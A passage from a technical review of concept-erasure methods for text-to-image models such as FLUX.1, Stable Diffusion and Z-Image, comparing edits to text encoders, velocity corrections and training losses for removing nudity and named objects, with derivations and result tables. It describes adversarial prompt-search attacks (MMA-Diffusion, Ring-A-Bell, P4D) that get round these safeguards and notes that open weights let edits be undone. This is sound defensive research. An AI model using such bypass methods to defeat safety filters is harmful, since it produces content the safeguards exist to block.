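In a sentence, however, the encoder mixes in the context and encodes the same word as $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The edit maps this to $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. It moves the first component to the anchor as intended, but leaves the third and largest component unchanged. If the image model has learned to associate that component with the target, it may still draw the target.

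Adding the sentence vector to the erasure list helps only partly. The least-squares solution then maps the sentence vector to $(0, 0.8, 0.4)$, which halves its third component, but also changes the preserved $(0,0,1)$ to $(0, 0.16, 0.68)$. The target in context overlaps with a preserved concept, so no matrix can satisfy both requirements.

In a real encoder, information about the concept also spreads to the vectors for other words. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a nude woman in a forest", where the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information about "nude". In CLIP's text encoder, a word affects only the positions after it, whereas in T5 it can affect all of them.

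In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an erasure method was much easier to bypass when it was trained to correct only the tokens expressing the target concept than when it was trained to correct every token. Prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that searches for wording to get round safety measures, produced nudity in 28.3% of cases with the first kind of training and 1.2% with the second. The test involved only CLIP, but in T5 the target concept should leak into other tokens at least as widely.

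### Double Projections: editing before the words mix

An erasure method can avoid the context problem by editing the embedding layers, where each token receives its starting vector and "church" has the same vector in every sentence. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* does this in FLUX.1. The paper refers to "the embedding layers of our encoders" but doesn't specify whether that means CLIP, T5 or both.

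The method also changes UCE's formula, which sacrifices some preservation when erased and preserved concepts overlap. Double Projections makes preservation a strict condition. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction at right angles to the preserved concepts. Then $x = U^T c$ is the part of the target $c$ that no preserved concept shares, and the new matrix is

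$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \frac{W^{\text{old}}(c_* - c)\,x^T U^T}{\|x\|^2}$$

For a preserved vector $p$, $U^T p$ is zero and the added term vanishes. For the target, the formula gives exactly $W^{\text{old}}c_*$, the old output for the anchor. If the target lies almost entirely within the space of preserved concepts, however, $x$ is tiny and the change to the matrix is very large. This projection is the second of two. The first is optional and builds the anchor by projecting the target onto a space spanned by several harmless concepts.

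The FLUX.1 experiment erased ten ImageNet objects one at a time and measured how often a classifier still recognised them:

| | Unedited | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 99% | 63% | 12% |
| Gas pump | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| Golf ball | 100% | 76% | 1% |
| Mean over all ten objects | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.3% |
| Loss of accuracy on the other nine | – | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

(The paper prints a mean of 1.0% for Double Projections, but its ten figures average 1.3%. Its text also gives 23.9% as UCE's damage to other objects, which is really UCE's erasure score.)

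The projections may not account for all of this gap. UCE's published code uses only the last token of a phrase, so for "golf ball" it redirects "ball" and leaves "golf" unchanged. That could explain the results for golf balls and perhaps gas pumps, but not churches. The comparison also excludes ESD on the grounds that it needs noise predictions, although EraseAnything applies ESD's loss to velocities without difficulty.

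All ten targets are objects with a name. Editing the starting vectors has little effect on a prompt that describes a church without using the word "church".

### HiRM: editing CLIP alone

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) changes only CLIP, leaving T5 and the image model as they are. It builds on Diff-QuickFix (Diff-Q), a 2023 method based on the finding that visual attributes in CLIP's text encoder are concentrated in its first block. Diff-Q edits one matrix in that block in closed form.

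On Stable Diffusion, Diff-Q reduced the share of images with nudity from 24.81% to 7.09% on a subset of I2P. Lee and colleagues then pushed the first block's output for nudity prompts towards random vectors. This reduced the share to 0.75%, but it also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.187. They suggest that the early layers hold general building blocks that many concepts share.

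Their own method, HiRM, therefore separates the weights that it changes from the output that it tries to control. It trains only the first block but measures the loss at the last one, where the encoder has assembled the full meaning:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - k\,\hat r_t\big\|^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ of a prompt that names the target, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length 1, and $k$ sets the strength. A second version replaces the random vectors with those of an anchor concept.

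Lee and colleagues then put the random-vector version of the edited CLIP into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. Ring-A-Bell is another attack that searches for prompts, while the I2P prompts are not attacks.

| Edit to FLUX.1 [dev] | Ring-A-Bell, 16-token prompts | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 |
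| Diff-Q | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 |
| HiRM | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 |
| ESD | 41.05 | 7.10 | 2.93 |
| ESD and HiRM | 12.63 | 3.30 | 2.51 |
| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 6.60 | 2.64 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM | 3.16 | 2.50 | 1.57 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.58 | 3.20 | 1.83 |
| Concept Ablation and HiRM | 3.16 | 4.40 | 1.11 |

HiRM reduces nudity by roughly half or slightly more on the attack prompts, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions stays at 0.308. On I2P, HiRM reduces nudity by only 28%, and Diff-Q has almost no effect. ESD's 35% reduction on I2P is about twice what the three earlier studies found. Concept Ablation outperforms EraseAnything in every column.

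### What CLIP controls when T5 carries the prompt

HiRM's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 give a rough idea of how much less influence CLIP has in FLUX.1. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, HiRM reduced nudity on I2P from 17.80% to 0.96%, a cut of 95%. In FLUX.1, an ordinary prompt can still specify nudity through T5's tokens after the concept has been erased from CLIP.

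The larger effect on attack prompts may occur because Ring-A-Bell uses CLIP's vectors to search for its prompts, and editing CLIP disrupts those vectors. Prompts optimised against T5 would be a harder test.

Yet combining edits shows that the CLIP summary vector matters. HiRM on its own leaves 43% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks that succeed without it. If it left the same proportion when added to EraseAnything, the attack success rate would fall from 29.47% to about 13%, but it falls to 3.16%. EraseAnything works on the T5 text tokens inside joint attention and doesn't touch that vector, so each edit probably blocks attacks that the other misses. Adding HiRM doesn't always help. With Concept Ablation, it raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 3.20% to 4.40%.

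### TEA: aligning T5 as well

Farashah and colleagues edit T5 along with CLIP. Their method, TEA (text encoder alignment), uses 50 prompts containing nudity, each paired with five harmless anchor prompts. For example, one anchor for "topless woman in garden" is "woman in floral summer dress in garden". They train a small network, called a discriminator, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart by their token vectors, and train the encoder to make those vectors indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the anchor prompts' vectors close to their original values.

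The justification is a bound on the risk $R$, the probability that an image shows the target:

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

The term $d$ measures how well the best possible classifier could separate the two sets of encoded prompts. If $d$ is zero, target prompts can't produce nudity more often than anchor prompts do. This bound only covers prompts drawn from the same distribution as the target prompts. Attack prompts come from a different distribution, so robustness to them must be tested experimentally.

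In Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA trains both CLIP encoders and T5, each with its own discriminator. This lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 42.79% to 7.49%. The best competing method, DES, which also retrains the text encoder, lowered it to 24.86%. TEA damaged ordinary images slightly more than DES did, with a CLIP score of 31.13 against 32.12 for DES and 32.25 for the unedited model.

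FLUX.1 [dev] uses the same T5 and one of the same CLIP encoders, so Farashah and colleagues could move the edited encoders across without retraining. They scored the images with NudeNet and then with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety:

| Attack | NudeNet, before and after TEA | LlavaGuard, before and after TEA |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% → 12.20% | 11.50% → 0.30% |
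| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% → 48.10% | 46.84% → 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% → 13.22% | 20.66% → 0.83% |

The two detectors disagree widely even on the unedited model. Farashah and colleagues looked at images that NudeNet had flagged after erasure and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They suspect that FLUX's realistic skin texture triggers the detector. Lee and colleagues had used NudeNet at the same threshold on the same attack and found nudity in only 25.40% of the unedited model's images, so HiRM and TEA can't be compared directly using the two studies' percentages.

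Both detectors do show a substantial reduction in nudity with the transferred encoders. How much of that is due to T5 is unclear, because Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders together. A run with only the edited T5 would show its contribution. The FLUX.1 comparison also lacks a measure of image quality.

As with attention redirection, anyone with the open weights can undo these edits, in this case by reloading the public versions of CLIP and T5. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who modify the weights.

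### Encoders that are full language models

FLUX.2 and Z-Image use a full language model as their text encoder (Qwen3 in Z-Image). The experiments on HiRM, Double Projections and TEA cover only CLIP and T5, so it is unknown how well any of these methods would work on the newer models.

TEA looks easiest to transfer because it needs only prompt pairs and an encoder that produces token vectors. HiRM depends on a finding about CLIP's first block, which may not hold for a language model with a different training task. Editing starting vectors is possible in any model that has them, but may achieve less in a language model. Such a model can connect "the painter of The Starry Night" with Van Gogh even when the prompt omits his name, and could pass that connection on to the image model. An erasure method could instead intervene at the layer that projects Qwen3's output into Z-Image's transformer,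 or use a sparse autoencoder to find the concept inside the encoder.

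## Flow-matching and few-step models: erasing in the velocity field

An edit to a text encoder or an attention layer has to suit one architecture. Outputs vary much less between models. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and Z-Image have different layers, but each takes a noisy latent and a prompt and predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should change. A method that works on velocities doesn't need to depend on how the text enters the model.

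### ESD in velocities

A flow-matching model trains on the mixtures $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ of an image latent $x_0$ and noise $x_1$. All mixtures of one such pair lie on a straight line, and the network learns to predict the direction along it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\|_2^2$$

Lines from many images pass near any $x_t$. The network's inputs don't identify a single line, so it learns the lines' average direction. The prompt shifts this average by making some images more likely than others. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from random noise at $t = 1$ and takes small deterministic steps against the velocity, $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, until $t = 0$.

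The Double Projections paper leaves ESD out of its FLUX.1 comparison because ESD needs noise predictions. Taken literally, this is correct, since FLUX.1 doesn't output noise. Several other groups have nevertheless run ESD on FLUX.1 by putting velocities in the same formula. They can do so because either quantity can be calculated from the other. A predicted velocity $v$ at the point $x_t$ implies the noise $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v$, and substituting this into ESD's target gives

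$$\epsilon(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] \;=\; x_t + (1-t)\,\big(v(\varnothing) - \eta\,[v(c) - v(\varnothing)]\big)$$

The expression in the round brackets is the velocity version of ESD's target, so both versions define the same change. Their squared errors differ by a factor of $(1-t)^2$, which affects only the weight of each noise level in training. The incompatibility is in the published code, not the method.

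Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Differential Vector Erasure* that older methods that steer generation as it runs depend on the random steps of diffusion sampling and break down when sampling is deterministic. Their main example is Safe Latent Diffusion, which compares the predictions for the user's prompt and for an unsafe concept, value by value, and corrects wherever the two are close. In FLUX.1, nearly all velocities become close towards the end of generation, so the comparison stops being informative. The strongest official settings left 362 of 605 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts. Searching for better settings reduced the count to 218 but blurred the pictures. These results show that Safe Latent Diffusion transfers badly, but they are weak evidence about diffusion methods in general, since diffusion models can also sample without randomness, and Zhang and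 colleagues run two older training methods on FLUX.1 themselves.

### What guidance distillation changes

Guidance distillation taught FLUX.1 [dev] to give the guided prediction in a single pass, with the guidance scale $\alpha$ as an extra input. If the distillation were perfect, the network would compute

$$v_{\text{dist}}(c, \alpha) = v(\varnothing) + \alpha\,[v(c) - v(\varnothing)]$$

where $v$ on the right is the model before distillation. ESD needs $v(c)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ separately. In this ideal case an empty prompt would still supply the second, because with $c = \varnothing$ the bracket is zero and only $v(\varnothing)$ remains. ESD's target then becomes

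$$v_{\text{dist}}(\varnothing) - \eta\,[v_{\text{dist}}(c) - v_{\text{dist}}(\varnothing)] \;=\; v(\varnothing) - \eta\alpha\,[v(c) - v(\varnothing)]$$

At a typical guidance scale of 3.5, the distilled model learns a reversal 3.5 times as strong as the same $\eta$ would give before distillation. But FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion end up with the same formula, because Stable Diffusion's sampler multiplies the reversed difference by $\alpha$ after training and nothing multiplies it later in FLUX.1.

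ESD may work less well on a distilled model because its target depends on the model's response to an empty prompt. Distillation makes a network accurate on the kinds of prompts used in training. If few of those were empty, the network's response to an empty prompt may be a poor estimate of $v(\varnothing)$, and ESD's target contains this estimate twice at $\eta = 1$. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that ESD removes much less nudity from FLUX.1 than from Stable Diffusion 3, which runs two passes, but the two models also differ in other ways. Applying ESD to the same model before and after distillation would show whether distillation makes it less effective.

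A method can avoid the problem by comparing two real prompts, one for the target $c$ and one for the anchor $c_*$. The unprompted part then cancels:

$$v_{\text{dist}}(c_*, \alpha) - v_{\text{dist}}(c, \alpha) = \alpha\,[v(c_*) - v(c)]$$

Distillation makes this difference longer but doesn't change its direction. Most of the newer methods for FLUX.1 rely on such a pair.

### Differential Vector Erasure step by step

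Differential Vector Erasure, or DVE, leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity at each step of generation. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign of the velocity so that it points from noise to image, written $u = -v$ here. At every step the sampler does the following:

1. It predicts three velocities at the current latent, $u_{\text{user}}$ for the user's prompt, $u_{\text{anc}}$ for the anchor and $u_{\text{era}}$ for the target.
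2. It computes the difference $\Delta = u_{\text{anc}} - u_{\text{era}}$, which points from the target towards the anchor.
3. It measures how far the user's velocity goes in that direction, $s = u_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta / \|\Delta\|$. A strongly negative $s$ means that the picture is heading for the target.
4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, it corrects the velocity to $u_{\text{user}} + \gamma(\tau - s)\,\Delta/\|\Delta\|$. Otherwise it changes nothing.
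5. It takes the step with the resulting velocity.

Suppose that velocities had only two components. Let the target "naked woman" have the velocity $(4, -2)$ and the anchor "dressed woman" $(4, 2)$. Then $\Delta = (0, 4)$, and $s$ is simply the second component of the user's velocity. With $\gamma = 3$, the correction works out as follows:

| User's prompt | Velocity | $s$ | With $\tau = -0.5$ | With $\tau = 0$ | Adding $3\Delta$ every time |
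|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | $(4, -2)$ | $-2$ | $(4, 2.5)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 10)$ |
| The anchor | $(4, 2)$ | $2$ | unchanged | unchanged | $(4, 14)$ |
| An apple | $(3, -0.3)$ | $-0.3$ | unchanged | $(3, 0.6)$ | $(3, 11.7)$ |

The first component, which represents everything the target and anchor share, never changes. The apple's $s$ is slightly negative by chance, and the threshold is negative so that the method leaves such cases unchanged. Adding the difference every time would alter all three pictures.

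The test in step 3 assumes that the target lies on the negative side of $\Delta$, but it may not. If the target's velocity were $(4, 1)$ and the anchor's $(4, 5)$, $\Delta$ would be the same, but a prompt for the target would score $s = 1$ and would not be corrected. The test is safe when the two velocities have the same length, because a prompt for the target then scores $-\|\Delta\|/2$.

This also helps to interpret the paper's setting of $\tau = -15$. When the velocities are equally long, a prompt for the target triggers the correction only while $\|\Delta\|$ is above 30. The differences become very small near the end of generation, so DVE should stop making corrections there, and Zhang and colleagues observed that its corrections fade in the last steps. They generated 512 by 512 images. A larger image has a longer latent, and so longer velocity and difference vectors, which make the scores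 larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The same threshold would probably trigger corrections too easily at higher resolutions.

The threshold and strength control a steep trade-off. The table shows exposed body parts on I2P and image quality on COCO captions:

| Setting | Body parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX.1 [dev] | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 |
| $\gamma = 2$, correcting every time | 22 | 24.83 | 41.54 |
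| $\gamma = 2$, $\tau = 0$ | 155 | 30.18 | 21.91 |
| $\gamma = 3$, $\tau = 0$ | 52 | 28.60 | 23.66 |
| $\gamma = 3$, $\tau = -15$ (the default) | 146 | 30.04 | 21.70 |

DVE needs three predictions per step instead of one, which raises the time per image from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps takes 8.56 seconds and leaves 212 body parts, so most of the effect comes from the early steps. Zhang and colleagues also averaged $\Delta$ over two sample prompts in advance and reused it for every image. This adds almost no time but leaves 226 body parts and raises FID to 25.27. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DVE reduced the count from 277 to 77 with its default settings.

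Users already have a simpler tool, the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. With "nudity" as the negative prompt, FLUX.1 produced 163 body parts, nearly as few as with DVE. But negative prompting fails when the user's prompt names the target. If the positive and negative prompts are both "banana", the difference between their predictions is zero, so the formula returns the prediction for a banana.

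### Where an older method beats a newer one

DVE's count of 146 is the lowest in its nudity table, but the figures for most of the other methods come from the EraseAnything paper. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them again for their other experiments, including the 2023 method Concept Ablation. All figures are percentages of images:

| | Unedited | ESD | Concept Ablation | EraseAnything | DVE |
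|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P | 8.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 30.8 | 15.4 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (16 tokens) | 97.9 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 5.3 |
| Nudity, P4D | 72.8 | 47.7 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| Erased object still recognised | 88.3 | 26.3 | 4.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
| Other objects recognised | 88.3 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| Three objects erased together, still recognised | 88.3 | 23.9 | 2.1 | 23.1 | 3.5 |
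| Other objects recognised after that | 88.3 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 55.6 | 71.7 |

Concept Ablation erases more than EraseAnything in every row of erasure results. It also beats DVE at erasing three objects together, though it damages other objects more. When erasing one object at a time, DVE leads Concept Ablation by only two pictures out of 240. DVE's lead is large on attack prompts. Its unweighted average over all seven sets of nudity prompts is 9.6%, compared with between 35% and 40% for the other three methods.

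These results make ESD's poor record on nudity in FLUX.1 look less like a fixed limit than it did in the earlier studies. The copied counts imply that ESD reduces nudity on I2P by 16%, but in Zhang and colleagues' own run the share of images with nudity fell by 43%. EraseAnything's reduction was 67% in the copied counts but 42% in the new run. The copied counts are of body parts and the new run counts images, which probably explains only part of the gap.

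The style experiment shows very little because the unedited model's pictures had hardly any recognisable Van Gogh style to erase. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for none of the 50 pictures and in its top five for only 22%.

Like attention redirection, DVE gives no protection once the weights are public. The methods that follow train the change into the model.

### EraseFlow: raising the probability of a safe path

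ESD trains on one partly denoised picture at a time, whereas *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) trains on the whole path from noise to image. The method generates a picture from the anchor prompt "fully dressed" and records every intermediate latent. It then computes the model's probability for each step of that path under the target prompt "nudity". These probabilities start low, and training raises them until the model follows the dressed path when the prompt asks for nudity.

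The mathematics comes from generative flow networks, models that learn to produce outcomes with a probability proportional to a reward. Writing $\hat x_t$ for the latents of the anchor path, the loss is

$$\Big(\log Z + \sum_t \log p_\theta(\hat x_{t-1} \mid \hat x_t, c) - \log\beta - \sum_t \log q(\hat x_t \mid \hat x_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability of each denoising step, and $q$ is the probability of the corresponding noising step. $Z$ is a learned constant, and $\beta$ is a fixed reward that every anchor path receives. Because the reward is fixed, the method doesn't need a detector for the target.

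On Stable Diffusion 1.4, EraseFlow reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 59.49% to zero after about three minutes of training. Erasure depended heavily on the anchor. On I2P, the nudity rate was 2.8% with "fully dressed" as the anchor, 7.0% with "a person in complete clothing" and 51.4% with "a bowl of fruit".

In FLUX.1 [dev], the same method reduced the rate on Ring-A-Bell only from 72.15% to 53.16%. On I2P, the rate fell from 36.66% to 16.90%, compared with 24.60% for EraseAnything and 33.09% for UCE. Kusumba and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller on flow models. They prove that if the loss is zero, the model's images for the target prompt have exactly the same distribution as those for the anchor. The proof assumes a genuinely random noising step, but FLUX.1's steps are deterministic, so it doesn't cover the flow-matching version. To apply the loss there,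 they set $q$ to 1 and add artificial randomness to the sampler so that $p_\theta$ is defined.

### GEM: attraction and repulsion

Grebe and colleagues worked out what remains of EraseFlow's loss in a flow model. With $q$ set to 1, its last term disappears. In the published settings $\log\beta$ is 25 and $\log Z$ starts near zero and changes slowly, so training does little more than push the probabilities up, and the two constants can go as well. The artificial randomness gives each step a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2$ around the point that the predicted velocity leads to. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a squared distance, and so

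$$\log p_\theta(\hat x_{t-1} \mid \hat x_t, c) = -\frac{\Delta t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\|v_\theta(\hat x_t, c) - \hat v_t\|_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the velocity that the anchor path actually followed. Making the safe path more probable is the same as training the model to predict the anchor's velocity when it reads the target prompt. Concept Ablation does this too, one point at a time.

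Grebe and colleagues checked the argument by removing parts of EraseFlow one after another and retraining. EraseFlow left nudity in 9.77% of images from I2P prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.79 between runs. The simplest version, with only the squared distance, left 8.49%, about 1.6 standard deviations lower. On two other sets of prompts, the differences were within one standard deviation. EraseFlow's advantage over ESD in FLUX.1 therefore doesn't come from the theory of flow networks. It more likely comes from using an anchor and many points per path.

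GEM, their own method, keeps both and adds a push away from the target. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, supplies two velocities at each latent:

$$d_{\text{pos}} = \|v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_*)\|_2, \quad d_{\text{neg}} = \|v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c)\|_2$$

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = \max(0,\; d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}})$$

The first distance pulls the edited model toward the anchor's velocity, and the second pushes it away from the target's original velocity. In the two-dimensional example, the edited model starts at $(4, -2)$ with $d_{\text{pos}} = 4$ and $d_{\text{neg}} = 0$. At $\eta = 1$, the setting used for nudity, the loss reaches zero at $(4, 0)$, halfway to the anchor. The loss then stops pushing the model, which may limit the damage to other content.

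The latents come from pictures that the model generates for the target prompt, and GEM uses only the first ten steps of each. Grebe and colleagues compared it with its predecessors in FLUX.1 [dev]. The percentages are images with nudity:

| Method | What the model learns to predict for the target prompt | Source of the latents | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
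| Unedited | – | – | 20.2 | 63.9 | 47.4 | – |
| ESD | The reverse of the target's contribution | Single points, target path | 17.6 | 62.1 | 41.5 | 32 |
| Concept Ablation | The anchor's velocity | Single points, anchor path | 12.4 | 47.2 | 25.4 | 35 |
| EraseFlow | The anchor's velocity | Whole anchor path | 9.8 | 42.5 | 17.3 | 16 |
| GEM | Closer to the anchor's velocity than to the target's | Start of the target path | 6.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 3.5 |

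Before GEM, the largest single improvement on Ring-A-Bell and P4D is from ESD to Concept Ablation, which replaces the unprompted prediction with an anchor. This would be expected if the empty prompt is unreliable in a distilled model, although the two methods also take their latents from different paths. Concept Ablation again did better than EraseAnything on four of six prompt sets, and Lee and colleagues found the same in their tests of HiRM. On a further set of risky prompts, Concept Ablation even beat EraseFlow, 32.8% to 36.7%.

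GEM changes ordinary pictures more than the weaker methods do. Grebe and colleagues measured FID between the edited and the original model's images, where zero means no change, and found 8.20 for GEM, 3.81 for EraseAnything and 2.47 for UCE. When the target is clearly defined, the side effects vary by case. After GEM erased Angela Merkel, three other politicians remained recognisable in 75% of images, compared with 17% after EraseFlow. After GEM erased the cartoon character Son Goku, related characters remained recognisable in 77% of images, compared with 95% after UCE. Naruto, who is drawn in a similar style, remained recognisable in only 34% after GEM.

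In a test of erasing the character Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3, GEM left him recognisable in 2 of 100 images and kept other characters in 90%. EraseFlow removed him completely but kept the others in only 31%. ESD supposedly doesn't suit flow matching, but it performed respectably, leaving him in 6 images and keeping the others in 83%.

### FlowErase-RL: training on a reward

ESD, EraseFlow and GEM all train the model to predict specified velocities. *FlowErase-RL* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores only finished images, without specifying which velocities would improve the score. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that became popular for training language models. The model generates a group of images for each prompt. The training code scores each image, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the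 steps that led to images with above-average scores more likely, and the steps that led to below-average ones less likely.

For nudity, the reward combines a detector with CLIP:

$$r_{\text{CE}} = \text{neutral} - 2 \times \text{sensitive} + \operatorname{CLIP}(x_0, c^{\top})$$

The detector gives the image a neutral score and a sensitive score, and $c^{\top}$ is the same prompt without the nudity. The first two terms add up to $0.7$ for an image scored 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive, and to $-1.4$ for one scored 0.2 neutral and 0.8 sensitive. For objects and styles, there is no detector, so the reward is just the CLIP term.

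A second reward protects unrelated concepts. The model generates images for unrelated prompts, and the reward is the CLIP match between image and prompt minus a penalty for drifting from a stored reference image. Each batch uses one of the two rewards, chosen at random. The protective reward becomes more frequent when the running average of the erasure reward rises above 0.7, and less frequent when it drops below 0.4. For "gas pump", training with the erasure reward alone left the object recognisable 88.8% as often as before. With both rewards, the rate was zero. It is surprising that erasure should need a preservation reward, and a single object is weak evidence that it does.

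The experiments use FLUX.1 [schnell], the few-step version of FLUX.1. On I2P, the count of exposed body parts fell from 602 to 53, compared with 201 for DVE, 360 for EraseAnything and 419 for ESD. Detections of male genitalia, however, rose from 4 to 11. The CLIP score on COCO captions rose from 31.33 to 32.57, but CLIP similarity is part of the training reward, so a higher score doesn't show that the pictures improved.

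Erasing several concepts at once remains difficult. When FlowErase-RL erased ten objects together, their recognition rate fell to 5.5% of its original value, but FID rose from 43.55 to 75.07. When it erased five, other objects kept only 71% of their original recognition rate. EraseFlow has a similar problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where 65.6% of celebrities remained recognisable after it erased a hundred of them together. *FlowErase-OPD* trains a separate expert for each concept and then distils the experts into a single LoRA, instead of adding up many LoRAs at reduced strength as EraseAnything does.

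### Minimalist Concept Erasure: a loss on the final image

Losses on individual velocities don't measure how errors across steps affect the finished image. A model can predict slightly wrong velocities at every step and still draw the target concept, or the small errors can add up and spoil a harmless picture. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) compares only the final outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, training minimises a distance between distributions of finished images and backpropagates through the entire generation process.

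With $N$ equal steps, step $k$ computes $x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{1}{N} v_\theta(x^{(k)}, c)$. A change in the weights alters the velocity at every step, and each alteration carries through all later steps. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(N)}} \left[\prod_{j=k+1}^{N-1}\Big(I - \frac{1}{N}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x^{(j)}}\Big)\right] \frac{\partial v_\theta(x^{(k)}, c)}{\partial \theta}$$

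with the later steps on the left of the product. Computing this normally requires the internal activations of all $N$ passes in memory at once, which is impractical for a model as large as FLUX.1. The method uses gradient checkpointing instead. It stores only the latent at each step and recomputes the activations of one pass at a time on the way back, trading extra computation for memory. It also doesn't fine-tune the original weights. It learns a mask over the network's neurons, which decides which of them to suppress.

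In Zhang and colleagues' nudity test, the method reduced the count of body parts from 605 to 362, with an FID of 22.47. This result is modest, behind both DVE and EraseAnything. But the test used FLUX.1 [dev] with 28 steps, where a gradient through the whole process takes the most computation. The method's main advantage is in few-step models, where the sum above has four terms or fewer.

### Erasing from FLUX.1 [schnell]

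Any method that generates complete images during training needs less compute when the model uses fewer steps. A group of eight images takes 224 forward passes at 28 steps and 32 at four. DVE's three predictions per step also add less computation when there are only four steps.

Methods that correct the path have fewer steps to work with in few-step models. DVE achieved most of its effect in the first 8 of 28 steps. In a four-step model, that stretch is roughly one step, so there is little opportunity to adjust a correction that is too weak or too strong. Methods that train on partly denoised images, such as ESD and GEM, have only three intermediate latents per image to learn from.

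The velocities may also represent something different in a few-step model. An ordinary flow-matching model predicts an average direction over many possible images, so the difference between its velocities for two prompts mostly reflects what each prompt's images have in common. A few-step model has to jump most of the way to one particular image. If the anchor and target prompts lead to different poses or backgrounds, the difference between their velocities includes those changes, and DVE would push against them too.

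The object experiment in FLUX.1 [schnell] is consistent with this. Sun and colleagues report how much of the original recognition rate survives each edit:

| Method | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| EraseAnything | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| DVE | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| FlowErase-RL | 0.8% | 98.1% |

ESD damaged the other objects as much as the target, and EraseAnything damaged them slightly more. DVE had preserved other objects almost perfectly in FLUX.1 [dev], but here it destroyed most of them. Unsuitable settings could explain this, because the comparison used each method's published defaults and DVE's threshold was chosen for [dev]. A careless port is not the obvious explanation, since Sun is also one of DVE's authors. DVE's FID in this experiment is also far better than the unedited model's (23.68 versus 43.55), which is hard to reconcile with a model that can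 no longer draw most objects.

Sun and colleagues ran [schnell] at 12 steps, although its developers designed it for one to four. Their results don't show how any of these methods performs in that range. Users can choose the number of steps, and an edit that works at 12 might not work at four.

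## Z-Image: text and image processed by the same weights

EraseAnything and GEM both edit FLUX.1 in its dual-stream blocks, where the text tokens have their own attention matrices. Z-Image, a model from Alibaba with about 6 billion parameters, has very few weights used only for text. The vectors from its text encoder and the patches of the noisy latent first pass separately through two transformer blocks each. The model then joins them into one sequence and sends it through 30 single-stream blocks, each of which applies the same attention matrices and feed-forward layer to every token. *Z-Image* gives saving parameters as the reason for this design.

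FLUX.1 also has single-stream blocks, but an erasure method can modify only the dual-stream blocks that come before them. Z-Image consists almost entirely of single-stream blocks.

### How an edit to a word reaches the picture

The smallest possible LoRA adds one column times one row to a weight matrix, $\Delta W = b\,a^T$. The output for a token vector $h$ becomes

$$(W + b\,a^T)\,h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

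Every token moves in the direction $b$, by an amount that depends on how closely it matches $a$. To erase a word, training would make $a$ similar to the word's vector. If both are $(1, 0)$, the word moves by the full $b$. An image patch with the vector $(0.3, 0.9)$ moves by $0.3\,b$, even though it may have nothing to do with the word. This overlap would be harmless in a text-only matrix, because image patches never pass through it. In Z-Image, it can shift any patch, in every edited block and at every denoising step.

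### Generation collapse

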